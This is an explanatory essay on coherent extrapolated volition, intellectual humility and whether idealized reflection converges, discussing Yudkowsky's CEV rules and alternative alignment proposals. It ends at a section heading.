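# Intellectual humility and convergence in extrapolated volition

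## Extrapolated volition, intellectual humility and the apparent conflict between them

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and knew themselves better. The idea is relevant to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because what people ask for often differs from what they want. An AI built on this idea would predict and act on the wishes of the extrapolated person, an idealized version of an actual person.

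Such a scheme works only if idealized reflection gives the extrapolated person values definite enough to guide a choice. If the AI acts for many people, their extrapolated values must also largely overlap. Intellectual humility seems to conflict with these requirements. It means recognizing that one's knowledge is limited and that one's views may be wrong, and psychologists who study wisdom rank it among the main features of good judgment. An intellectually humble person stays ready to revise any view, including views about what is valuable, so it is unclear whether they would ever settle on values an AI could use.

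### From Fred's diamond to the wishes of humankind

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a paper from the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the idea with an example. Fred has two boxes in front of him, one of which contains a diamond. He wants the diamond and guesses that it is in box A, so he asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Fred will be disappointed and will predictably wish he had chosen the other box. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

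The box example is easy because Fred lacks only one fact he needs to choose well. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code this Fred would want a benevolent AI to have. To answer, Fred would have to learn whole disciplines, resolve moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. This education would take years, and different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs. Even so, some of Fred's present wishes already apply. He would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, although he does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

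Yudkowsky names problems that can arise in extrapolating a person's volition. Spread is unpredictability in what the extrapolated person would want, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, such as refusing the banana if it is offered and complaining if it is not. He also describes distance, which increases as an extrapolated wish becomes harder to explain to the person's present self.

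Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on the extrapolated wishes of humankind where these agree. It changes people, in the prediction only, in four respects:

- They know more, as Fred does once he learns where the diamond is.
- They think faster, which also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simple one.
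- They are more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, when in truth he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred in him he would be horrified at the plan, so the plan does not belong to his volition.
- They have grown up farther together, so that the prediction includes the influence people have on one another.

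The AI acts on extrapolated wishes where the extrapolation converges and different people's wishes reinforce one another. Yudkowsky adds rules for cases where they do not. People's wishes about how their wishes should be extrapolated and interpreted also count, and these could end up replacing the whole procedure.

An AI that acts has to choose between options, one of which is leaving things as they are. To choose, it needs determinate values, meaning ones definite enough to rank the options it faces, but it does not need a complete moral theory. Fred's aversion to the paperclips ranks one option below nearly all others and leaves the rest unranked, which is enough for some choices. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to look for an acceptable solution across the range of their possible wishes rather than the best one. He also allows that extrapolation might show that humanity wants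 nothing coherent.

### What wisdom researchers mean by humility

In July 2019, a group of wisdom researchers met in Toronto to settle their disputes over what wisdom is. The psychologist Igor Grossmann and nine co-authors published the resulting common wisdom model in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020), which also drew on a survey of scientists in the field. The model has two components, perspectival metacognition and moral aspirations. Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life* (Glück, 2020) says that perspectival metacognition includes intellectual humility, considering different perspectives, seeking to balance divergent interests, and appreciating the wider context of an issue. The moral aspirations are balancing one's own interests with those of others, pursuing truth, and an orientation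 toward shared humanity, according to a passage from Grossmann's article reproduced on the Journal Entries podcast page *The Science of Wisdom by Igor Grossmann*.

Wisdom researchers consider humility an important part of wisdom. Glück reports a 2010 survey by Jeste and colleagues in which 30 experts rated the importance of 47 characteristics to wisdom on a scale from 1 to 9. Recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge scored highest, at 8.8. Acceptance of uncertainty in life scored 8.4 and value relativism 8.2. These ratings show what specialists mean by wisdom, but not that humble people reach better moral conclusions. Grossmann (2024) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Wisdom* that researchers have begun to examine when features of wisdom harm the individual or society.

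Researchers still disagree about how the two components fit together. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, point out that the article sometimes treats moral aspirations as what drives people to perspectival metacognition and sometimes treats the metacognition as a precondition for the aspirations. If the two are independent, a person could have all the reasoning skills and use them to manipulate others. Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020) returned to the relationship in their reply to critics, *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*. Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, still found the account of moral aspirations thin, and they report that members of the original group disagreed on whether wisdom requires a moral grounding. The dispute matters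 in practice for extrapolated volition because an instruction to make a person wiser has at least two parts, and humility belongs to only one of them.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, apply the model to AI. They want AI systems themselves to reason wisely. The puzzle about extrapolated volition concerns the people whose wishes an AI would predict, but the same account of reasoning applies to them. In the paper's view, wisdom is for intractable problems, which resist calculation. Some are intractable because the values at stake cannot be compared on one scale, others because the outcome would change the very preferences by which a person judges it. For such problems, they write, perspectival metacognition shifts the goal of reasoning from one "correct" answer to "maximal situational clarity", which a person attains by comparing and coordinating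 competing interpretations. If this is where ideal reflection ends, it seems to be a problem for CEV, because a person can see a situation very clearly and still have no ranking of the options.

### Why an extrapolated person should be humble

None of CEV's conditions mentions humility, but it would be odd if an extrapolated person lacked it. Yudkowsky describes a version of Fred who flatly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would still be indignant to find box A empty. This Fred's volition is muddled. His wishes conflict because he lacks the humility to admit that he could be mistaken, and this leaves an AI without a clear wish to act on.

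Knowing more also includes knowing how often people have been wrong about morality. Yudkowsky mentions racial segregation on American buses, which some living people remember, and wonders whether the present will look just as barbaric in a few years. Someone who had learned much from this history would not hold every moral view with complete confidence.

Extrapolation also makes people more like the people they wished they were, so anyone who would like to be less dogmatic gets a less dogmatic extrapolated self. This is probably the most legitimate way for humility to enter, because it comes from the person. Yudkowsky holds that only the person's own judgment of wisdom can determine what "wiser" means in the extrapolation, and he objects to programmers using their own criteria of wisdom to select whose wishes lead. A designer who prescribed the common wisdom model for everyone would face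 a similar objection. For people who admire unshakeable conviction, the requirement of humility has to rest on the other two considerations, that refusing to admit error muddles their wishes and that a better-informed person would know the record of past mistakes.

### Convergence over time, across routes and across people

Discussions of extrapolated volition use "convergence" to mean several different things. The question of whether people not yet born count as much as people now alive can illustrate the differences.

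Convergence over time means that one person's answer stops changing as they continue to reflect. Fred might go back and forth for decades and then settle on yes. Yudkowsky describes such a process for the definition of wisdom. A somewhat wiser Fred revises his definition, the Fred who meets that new definition revises it again, and the definition may eventually stop changing.

Convergence across routes means that the same person would reach the same answer whatever arguments, books and friends he encountered first. Suppose Fred would settle firmly on yes if he began with one philosopher and just as firmly on no if he began with another. Fred would converge over time in either case, but no single answer would count as what he would want. The remark that Fred's possible futures would write different AIs expresses doubt about this kind of convergence. Yudkowsky extends that doubt to the extrapolation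 procedure itself, because different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each optimal by its own standard.

Convergence across people is agreement between different extrapolated people, which is what "coherent" refers to in the name of CEV. Yudkowsky expects a fair amount of it. Some disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would remove, and he thinks that goodwill toward everyone adds up across people while mutual hatreds cancel out. He offers these as reasons for hope but gives no evidence of how much agreement they would produce.

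Humility bears most directly on convergence over time, since a person who keeps listening may keep changing their views. It could help or hinder the other kinds of convergence. Suppose Fred settles on yes, then learns that he would have settled on no had he read the books in another order. He has a reason to hold his answer more loosely, as would a Fred who had settled on no. Humility might then bring their answers closer together, or it might leave both without a firm answer.

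### The argument that humility leaves the AI without an output

The conflict can take the form of an argument:

1. An extrapolated-volition scheme gives an AI something to act on only if extrapolated people have determinate values.
2. Extrapolated people must be intellectually humble.
3. An intellectually humble person never closes a question about values.
4. An unclosed question about values yields no determinate value.
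5. Therefore the scheme gives an AI nothing to act on.

One could reject the demand for humility in step 2, but then an extrapolated person could reach definite values by ceasing to listen. This would give the AI a clear instruction, but little evidence of what the actual person would want after hearing the remaining arguments. The argument's weaker point is the word "unclosed" in steps 3 and 4.

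A question can be unclosed in two senses. The person may have an answer that a good enough reason would change, or they may currently have no answer. Humility requires the first kind of openness, so in that sense a humble person never closes a question about values. But an AI has no value to guide it only when the person currently has no answer. The argument reaches its conclusion by switching from the first sense to the second.

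People often hold verdicts that they are willing to revise. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a leading cardiologist who realizes that she does not understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether anything unusual about the patient limits the relevance of his expertise, and then adopts his view. Her humility leads to a decision, which she can still reverse if the patient gets worse. Daphne's problem is largely factual, so their example of Willa, whose children are fighting over money, is more relevant. Willa makes a judgment about values when she tells her children to compromise and put their relationship first, and she would question that advice if one child were exploiting the other. Both women are invented, so the examples show only that humility and a present verdict can go together, not whether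 they still would after ideal reflection on the hardest questions.

To repair the argument, its defender needs a reason to think that humble people would lack verdicts on questions an AI has to face. The wisdom literature offers some material. Lees and Young recount a case from the 2020 article in which someone must catch a train to deliver the rings for a wedding, and can only get a ticket by stealing it from a distracted and apparently wealthy stranger. An unwise person applies the rule that stealing is wrong and reaches a verdict. A wiser one also considers loyalty to the friends who are waiting, and so far has no way of weighing the two considerations. Kristjánsson and colleagues complain more generally that perspectival metacognition, as the model describes it, is inert, because taking up other perspectives shows how other people see a matter but not which way of seeing it is most appropriate.

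Johnson and colleagues have part of an answer. On their account, the verdicts come from rules of thumb, stories and formal methods, which each propose an action, and the metacognitive skills select among the proposals when they conflict. This explains how Willa reaches her advice, but it does not guarantee that the selection always succeeds, especially where the conflicting values have no common scale. So the argument does not prove that the scheme has no output, though a humble person may still have no verdict to report on particular questions. A verdict that is open to revision may also change after the AI has acted on it, which matters a good deal when the act is irreversible.

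### Two ways out

Calibrated confidence expresses humility through degrees of belief. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. A person is well calibrated when their credences match how often such claims prove right, so that about 70% of the claims they hold at 0.7 are true. A humble Fred could then report a credence of, say, 0.7 that the unborn count for as much as the living, and change it when he hears a better argument. An AI could use such figures to weigh its options. Johnson and colleagues see a comparable benefit for machines, since an AI with well-calibrated confidence can direct its caution at the most likely risks. They also observe that existing tests of calibration are often limited to well-defined laboratory tasks. Claims about value have no agreed answers to check against, so nobody can count how many of Fred's 0.7 claims turned out true. It is also unclear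 what the 0.7 is a credence in. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that a grand unifying theory of what to care about is waiting to be discovered, and expects that people will have to find the answer by making the decision. If he is right, Fred's figure may be just a forecast of where his own reflection would end, and that forecast has a definite target only if his reflection converges over time and reaches the same place by different routes.

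On some questions, a humble person may have no verdict because they suspend judgment, which means considering a claim and neither accepting nor rejecting it. Philosophers disagree on what else suspending judgment involves. If Fred worked through the arguments about the unborn and found them inconclusive, he might suspend judgment on that question and remain certain that nobody should cover the solar system with paperclips. The scheme would then give no answer to some questions, and its usefulness would depend on how many of the AI's choices required those answers. For such choices, the AI needs some rule other than Fred's verdict. It could wait, but a helper who withholds both boxes until Fred is sure also withholds the diamond. Yudkowsky provides for an AI that "suspends" when spread and muddle grow too large, meaning that it halts. This could happen even if no one suspends judgment, because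 extrapolated people might hold firm and opposite views.

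## What alignment proposals do when extrapolated people stay unsure

Halting is the last resort in CEV. Yudkowsky also describes how an AI should act on wishes that are only partly clear or partly shared, based on a set of rough quantities. He calls these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant, but they still show how CEV would treat people who remain unsure what they want after long reflection.

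### How CEV turns wishes into actions

Spread is the unpredictability of an extrapolated wish. Whether someone will want a banana tomorrow, for example, might depend on quantum randomness, on facts the AI lacks, or on a calculation too large to finish. A person's wish to become better can reduce spread or increase it. Someone undecided between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer, and the AI could then disregard the first two cities. But if someone has not decided what kind of person to become, that doubt may make millions of their other decisions harder to predict.

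Muddle weakens a wish even when the AI can predict it perfectly, because the person contradicts themselves. A wish is at short distance if the person would accept it as soon as someone explained it, like Fred's wish for box B. It is at medium distance if they would need a long education before it seemed obvious in hindsight, and at long distance if the person as they are now would find it incomprehensible.

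Before it acts, the AI looks for coherence, which Yudkowsky defines as strong agreement between many extrapolated people whose wishes on the matter are free of muddle and spread, with no strong disagreement from others. Coherence rises as more people actively agree and when they support their wishes with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". It falls as more people actively disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60%. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but he thinks coherence should be easier to counter than to create.

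The more tightly an action constrains the future, the more coherence it needs. Preventing one narrow outcome, such as a solar system full of paperclips, leaves nearly everything else open, so relatively little consensus is enough. Steering humanity into one narrow outcome requires a great deal of consensus. Spread, muddle and distance also weaken the case for "do this" faster than the case for "stop". Suppose there is an 80% probability that people's distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky does not think this would justify filling present lives with cheesecake, but he thinks it would probably justify preventing people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

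This asymmetry suits humble people fairly well. Someone unsure which future is best can still be confident that several would be terrible, and the rules give that confidence the most weight. However, it is not always clear whether a wish is a "stop" or a "do this". For example, Yudkowsky thinks later generations might condemn the present practice of keeping chimpanzees in cages. A wish to end it could count as a "stop" if one considers the chimpanzees, or as a "do this" if one considers the owners and laboratories that an AI would have to compel.

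Where the future course of humankind is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle together grow too large, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. If humanity's volition as a whole is too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

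### The AI's uncertainty and the person's own

An AI may be unsure what Fred would conclude, and Fred may be unsure himself. Either can happen without the other. For example, when the question is whether people not yet born count as much as the living, the AI might be confident that Fred would stay undecided, or Fred might reach a firm answer that the AI can't predict.

| | Fred would be sure | Fred would be unsure |
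|---|---|---|
| **The AI can predict him** | He would firmly answer yes. | He would hold "yes" at a credence of 0.7. |
| **The AI cannot predict him** | He would be firm, but the AI gives 70% to a firm yes and 30% to a firm no. | He would be unsure, and the AI cannot tell which way he would lean. |

Spread describes the bottom row. The 2004 paper has no separate term for the top-right case, where the AI knows exactly what Fred would think, and Fred would be unsure. Yudkowsky comes closest when he mentions people who are undecided about what kind of person to become, but he treats their indecision as a source of spread. He also imagines an AI that is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of the population agreeing on some proposition. The 99% is the AI's confidence in its forecast and the 78% to 82% is the share of people who would agree, so neither figure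 measures how sure those people would be.

The difference affects what the AI should do. If Fred will end up with a firm yes or a firm no, more information about his brain might help the AI predict which, and leaving options open makes sense because he will eventually decide. If he would settle at 0.7 and stay there, even a perfect forecast would show him still unsure. An AI that recorded only the number 0.7 could not tell these cases apart, so it might keep a choice open indefinitely, waiting for a decision Fred would never make.

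### Why humble people may count for less

Because coherence rises with "more settled philosophy", people whose philosophy is less settled may have less influence on the result. The following toy case illustrates this with made-up numbers, not Yudkowsky's formula.

Suppose 100 extrapolated people consider whether the AI should carry out some project. Sixty favor it, each with a credence of 0.7 that it is right. Thirty are certain that it is wrong, and ten have no view. Give each person a weight equal to their credence on their own side minus their credence on the other side:

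- Each supporter has a weight of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the supporters total 60 × 0.4 = 24.
- Each opponent has a weight of 1 − 0 = 1, so the opponents total 30 × 1 = 30.

The project loses, although its supporters outnumber its opponents two to one. To win, the supporters would need credences above 0.75, because at 0.75 each has a weight of 0.5 and the sides tie at 30. If the supporters suspended judgment, each would have a weight of zero. The example does not assume that the opponents know more, so they may have become certain by ignoring arguments that the supporters took seriously.

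If the thirty certain people wanted the project and the sixty unsure people opposed it, the supporters would lead by 30 to 24. But CEV sets a higher bar for positive action, so the project might still not go ahead. So under these rules, overconfidence gives people more power to block things than to make them happen.

Strength of feeling could partly make up for uncertainty, since Yudkowsky lists it as an alternative to settled philosophy. Someone can be unsure whether fish suffer and still care intensely about what happens to them if they do. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia article on the proposal, gives a case where strength seems to count. Most of humanity would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could meet people's needs, so a small minority that strongly opposed it should be decisive. Here a strong preference reflects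 how much is at stake for someone, which has little to do with how sure they are. A rule that measured strength and certainty separately would treat humble people better, but it would need safeguards. In a note added to the article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts a warning from Thomas Cederborg about bargaining schemes such as a moral parliament, in which delegates for different moral views negotiate. If the rule for what happens when talks fail is badly chosen, 1% of the population who sincerely wanted everyone else to suffer could extort the rest.

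Another possible repair is to weight people by their calibration. If the AI found that only 70% of the claims the opponents were certain of turned out true, it could treat their certainty as a credence of 0.7. Each opponent would then have a weight of 0.4, and the project would win 24 to 12. Since moral claims have no agreed answers, the AI would have to use a record of factual predictions, but someone who forecasts elections well may misjudge how reliable their views about the unborn are. A person can also be perfectly calibrated and give no guidance, for example by always reporting 0.5 on a set of yes-or-no questions where half the answers are yes.

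Yudkowsky objects to programmers choosing whose wishes take priority. He would also strongly dislike extrapolated people voting to weight one another by wisdom and kindness, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". He argues that if even the wisest people are not good enough, the AI should extrapolate them farther, and then it may as well extrapolate everyone.

The same argument suggests a better way to correct overconfidence. The AI could predict what the thirty opponents would think after learning how often people with their kind of certainty had been mistaken, rather than discounting their views. If their confidence dropped to 0.7, the result would again be 24 to 12, without anyone losing voting power. But an opponent who learned about this track record and still admired unshakeable conviction would keep a weight of 1.

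### The rules become optional

By the time Yudkowsky published the paper, he had demoted the coherence and influence rules because he realized he had been confusing two purposes for CEV. One was to be an "initial dynamic", the procedure that runs first and determines what people would like to replace it with. The other was to be a "Nice Place to Live", an arrangement under which people might live for some time. He moved the rules to the second purpose, as optional additions.

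His reason was that if large changes require broad agreement, people may be unable to move far from whatever the programmers built, even when something much better is available. Compromise is itself a rule about how to make rules, and it would be hard to remove if people first had to compromise on how to remove it. He therefore suggests that a sufficiently strong win might have to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. The old rules could appear at that stage only if they did not hold back change in this way.

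So CEV need not contain anything like the 60-against-30 arithmetic. But an initial dynamic has to combine people's wishes somehow, and the word "strong" in "strong win" raises the same difficulty, because people who are sure how the world should be run may find it easier to produce one than people who suspect they are wrong. The change may also remove some protection, since the demoted rules included the extra caution about "do this". Yudkowsky calls forcing a confident answer "a huge no-no" in his answers to readers' questions, so the refusal to guess seems to remain.

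### If extrapolated wishes do not cohere

The 2004 paper lets programmers try again by testing how far to extrapolate and trying an alternative order for the steps, so long as they search few options and accept the first adequate one. Yudkowsky also wants a "Last Judge", a person who checks that the predicted outcome makes sense and can only approve or stop it. If the programmers' attempts fail, the project should end.

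Arbital's later answer is more optimistic. The AI should ignore the places where people's extrapolated wishes don't cohere. For example, it would protect people from a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but it wouldn't choose their pizza toppings. If the wishes cohere nowhere, the designers have probably chosen a silly definition of extrapolated volition and should rethink it. Giving hungry people pizza with a topping they like helps them in the ordinary sense, so the article argues that a theory on which nobody can help a large group must be wrong.

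That argument is convincing for food and survival, where most people already agree. It gives less reason to expect agreement on questions where reflection might make people less sure. Designers who treated every widespread failure as a mistake in the definition could also never discover that humanity really wants nothing coherent. Arbital addresses part of this risk, warning that a project that needed a dozen attempts would be using a bad method, and that its final version would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

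The article also discusses a single person with inconsistent preferences, who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three and see what they take, give them the one they would enjoy most, or let them choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. The helper could also work out what they would ask for if they knew their preferences were circular. If that answer varied wildly with how the helper explained the problem, the helper should return to one of the simpler methods. This is a sensible way to treat someone whose conclusions depend on how they reach them, because they still have a few stable preferences, such as not wanting to be poisoned, that the helper can act on.

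An AI can easily ignore a dispute over toppings, because everyone can choose their own. A dispute over whether to leave resources for people not yet born is harder to ignore, because the living cannot each have their own policy for a shared planet, and the unborn cannot choose at all. If the AI leaves the matter alone, living people will either use the resources or save them, and one side will have won. The AI therefore needs a default for such questions, and choosing one also requires values.

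### Wise strategies instead of right values

Johnson and colleagues doubt that alignment should aim at a settled set of values. People disagree about whether an AI should provide only accurate information or also avoid reinforcing harmful stereotypes, and cultures differ in how they weigh happiness against liberty. Today's values may also be mistaken, as many past values now seem to be, and building them into AI could stall moral progress. Johnson and colleagues instead propose aligning AI with the right strategies for reasoning "rather than the 'right' values".

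One such strategy is a bias toward inaction, in which the AI would refrain from any action that risked harm according to any of several conflicting human norms. To apply it, the AI would have to learn what the conflicting perspectives are and avoid overconfidence about them. Perspectival metacognition, the cluster of skills that includes humility, would help it do both. The proposal would also have wise AI systems join governments and markets, which already direct people with different interests toward useful ends. People and machines would then let values evolve toward a shared reflective equilibrium, a state in which general principles and judgments about particular cases fit together after repeated adjustment.

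This approach requires much less agreement than CEV before an AI can act, but it still needs a definite list of norms that can block an action, a definition of harm, and some threshold for risk. A long list could forbid almost everything, and sometimes acting and refraining would each break a norm. Suppose an AI controls a reserve of fuel. People who count the unborn fully would say that burning it harms later generations, while people who do not would say that leaving it in the ground harms the living poor. A bias toward inaction would leave the fuel in the ground, but only by treating the harm from doing nothing as less important, which many people would dispute.

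Training also needs definite answers. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving a model test cases and rewarding it only when both its reasoning strategy and its output are correct. The graders must therefore already have a view of which output is correct, or at least which outputs a wise person could defend. The shared equilibrium also reintroduces convergence over time and across people, but as something society might approach after the AI has begun to act. The article is an opinion piece and does not test whether AI systems trained this way would behave better.

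### A floor below which values do not count

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want to fix more in advance. Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement above correction. They argue that even sincere local values can be bad guides, citing a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on the job is never justifiable. They conclude that AI should meet a non-negotiable floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to people's differing values only above it.

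The floor has the structure of a constrained optimization problem. The AI maximizes competence, meaning how well it solves the user's problem, but it must stay accurate, honest and lawful no matter how much competence it would gain by doing otherwise. For example, it may not lie to a patient to make them take their medicine, even if the lie would work. When no response satisfies every constraint, the AI refuses.

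Kazeev and Phan choose these items because evaluators can check each against something other than popular approval. They would measure accuracy by forecasting scores and calibration tests, competence by results such as whether a business survives, and honesty by comparing the confidence a model expresses with the probabilities it computes internally. They use "lawfulness" to mean that rules apply predictably and impersonally, so an AI should not help with bribery or fabricate evidence, but they do not claim that every law is just.

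In their view, CEV still makes human wishes the test of what is right, which requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation. The floor is supposed to rest on means that help with almost any set of goals, namely accurate beliefs, competent work, honesty and predictable rules, so people who cannot agree on goals have reason to accept it. CEV also presupposes part of the floor, since it depends on what people would want if they knew more. If idealized people endorsed deceiving people for their own good, an AI following CEV would do so, while one bound by the floor would not.

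This has some appeal for a humble person, because the floor does not depend on their reaching a verdict about the unborn. But the AI still needs a goal, which Kazeev and Phan leave to the user. For contested goals, such as growth versus conservation, they would have the AI present the range of reasonable views. That works for a system that answers questions. But an AI managing a river for a million people cannot give each of them the water level they prefer, and the floor does not include a method for choosing a level.

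The line between the floor and legitimate disagreement is also less clear than Kazeev and Phan suggest. They list the physical punishment of children among the views an AI should not endorse, yet they report that it is legal in the home in more than 130 jurisdictions. Lawfulness therefore does not rule it out everywhere. Evidence of developmental harm could, but only after someone has decided that a child's development matters more than, say, obedience. Kazeev and Phan accept that their preference for external tests belongs to a particular tradition, but reply that AI developers have already adopted it in practice. This shows that the floor is workable for those developers, but not that people with other values would accept it after reflection.

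### Appropriate behavior without agreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), a group based mostly at Google DeepMind, reject the CEV framing more directly in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They object that it makes all moral disagreement look like the result of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. They think societies contain deep disagreements that no argument will remove, but function anyway because they have ways of handling conflict, such as laws, courts, legislatures and informal norms about what is appropriate.

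What counts as appropriate depends on context. A comedy-writing assistant may use language that would be unacceptable from an assistant in a kindergarten. Following the political philosopher Michael Walzer, Leibo and colleagues argue that people live by the detailed morality of their own culture, and that a morality acceptable to everyone would contain very little, if it existed at all. They therefore propose that communities customize their own AI systems. Where people must share a system, every design decision creates winners and losers, and a good arrangement keeps the losers engaged in society.

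This description of CEV is somewhat unfair, since Yudkowsky allows that extrapolated people might still disagree. Leibo and colleagues also discuss his thought experiment in which religious terrorists building a superintelligence ask what advice they would want an atheist builder to follow. In their retelling, the two sides discover that they agree on a single extrapolated volition. In Yudkowsky's original, they agree on a procedure, which the terrorists expect to lead to Islam, and he writes that he does not know whether the two projects would have anything left to fight over.

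The positive proposal is more useful for the problem of humility. A court can rule on a boundary dispute while the judge has doubts and the losing neighbor remains unconvinced. Such institutions give people a definite decision even when no one has definite values on the underlying question. If an AI could rely on these decisions, it would matter less whether extrapolated people ever settled. There would still have to be definite answers about which community's norms apply, what those norms currently are, and which body decides when communities clash.

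Existing norms can be terrible. Leibo and colleagues themselves note that past societies considered slavery appropriate. An AI that had followed the norms of a slave society would have helped to maintain it, and extrapolation is meant to avoid this outcome. They could reply that norms change and that communities can experiment and copy what works. But judging whether an institution is healthy, or whether a change is an improvement, seems to require a standard beyond what people currently find appropriate.

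They also doubt that "considered more arguments" has a neutral meaning, because what counts as a good argument varies between communities. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) goes further and names an "Axiom of Rational Convergence" that much alignment thinking appears to assume. The axiom is roughly that rational discussion under good enough conditions would lead people to agree. The paper compares it to the parallel axiom in geometry, which mathematicians can replace without contradiction to get a different geometry. If the comparison holds, a theory of AI safety can do without the axiom. People might still converge, though, because that depends on how they actually reason, whichever axioms a theory adopts.

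### Claude's constitution

AI companies already have to tell their systems how to act while moral questions remain open. *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the character that Anthropic wants for its AI model Claude. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* states the aim as "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" that can handle moral uncertainty and disagreement in real decisions. The constitution treats moral knowledge as still evolving and recommends "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" rather than giving Claude a fixed ethical theory. (Metaethics concerns what moral claims are and whether any of them are true.) The blog post *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’* quotes this passage and objects that a technology with so much influence needs firmer guidance.

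*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes passages that give somewhat firmer guidance. Anthropic hopes that Claude, like people, can act ethically without first resolving hard philosophical questions. It cares less about Claude's theorizing than about its practical skill, which many people from different ethical traditions should be able to recognize as sensible and open-minded. A utilitarian and a Kantian may both admire the way someone breaks bad news to a friend, although they would explain its merits differently. Such agreement is likely to be weakest in unfamiliar cases, where the traditions have no shared examples of good conduct.

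Anthropic limits this kind of judgment with a set of hard constraints and by having Claude put broad safety above its other ethics. Broad safety roughly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Anthropic's stated reason is that it worries its attempt to give Claude good values will fail. The company therefore makes some rules firm out of humility about its own work, and those rules have to be determinate even when Claude's moral credences are not. The shutdown rule in the 2004 design has a similar role.

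The firm parts also favor some moral views over others. An article in Lawfare reports that Anthropic admits its framework is "not fully neutral" between ethical and philosophical positions, and adds that many traditions put family or community before individual autonomy. Calibrated uncertainty does not remove this problem. A model can give some credence to each tradition, but it still has to choose when they recommend different actions, and the credences alone do not determine the choice.

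## Philosophical arguments on whether ideal reflection reaches one answer

An AI needs fallbacks such as halting or keeping options open mainly if ideal reflection often fails to reach one answer. Long before AI companies had to consider whether it does, philosophers argued about the question, mostly in a debate about what is good for an individual person. Few of their arguments assume that the person reflecting is humble, so they help show how much of the difficulty would exist without humility.

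### Whether one mind can compare every life

According to full-information accounts, a person's good is what they would want if they were fully informed. Loeb (1995) quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's version, which imagines a person "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and free of errors in reasoning. Railton asks what this person would want his actual self to want. This idea is close to extrapolated volition, although Railton is defining one person's good and CEV combines the wishes of many people.

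Information matters because people can want things that turn out badly for them. David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be miserable. In Sobel's view, a desire based on a false picture of an option is not fully a desire for that option.

Sobel defends this reason for informing people's desires, but he also wrote one of the best-known attacks on the theory. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that it is unworkable. To compare two lives, the informed person has to know what it would be like to live each of them, and some of that knowledge may come only from living them. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of the argument, describes two ways in which someone might get it:

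- **Serial:** One person lives every possible life in turn and remembers them all. The trouble is that earlier lives change later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss, which nobody can experience properly after a thousand others.
- **Amnesia:** The person forgets each life before starting the next, so every first kiss really feels like one. But each verdict then comes from someone who knows only one life, and the verdicts may conflict. The person needs a method for combining them, and different methods might favor different lives.

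Sobel also suspects that the human limits removed by idealization play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). For example, someone with one short life may treasure a marriage partly because it rules out other marriages, and a being that had lived through all of them might not understand why anyone would treasure it.

Gwern replies that the argument requires an evaluator who never makes mistakes, a standard no moral system could meet. If that standard is dropped, an evaluator with incomplete knowledge may be good enough. Readers of the outline add that some comparisons are easy, since a day with a good book is better than a day of beatings by angry baboons. Other pairs of lives may have no ranking, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

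These replies are good enough for many of the choices an AI would face, because the AI only has to rank the available options. They help less with choices far outside human experience, such as whether to live as a digital mind, because anyone who knew that life vividly enough to judge it might no longer value things as a human does.

### Whether the informed self keeps its authority

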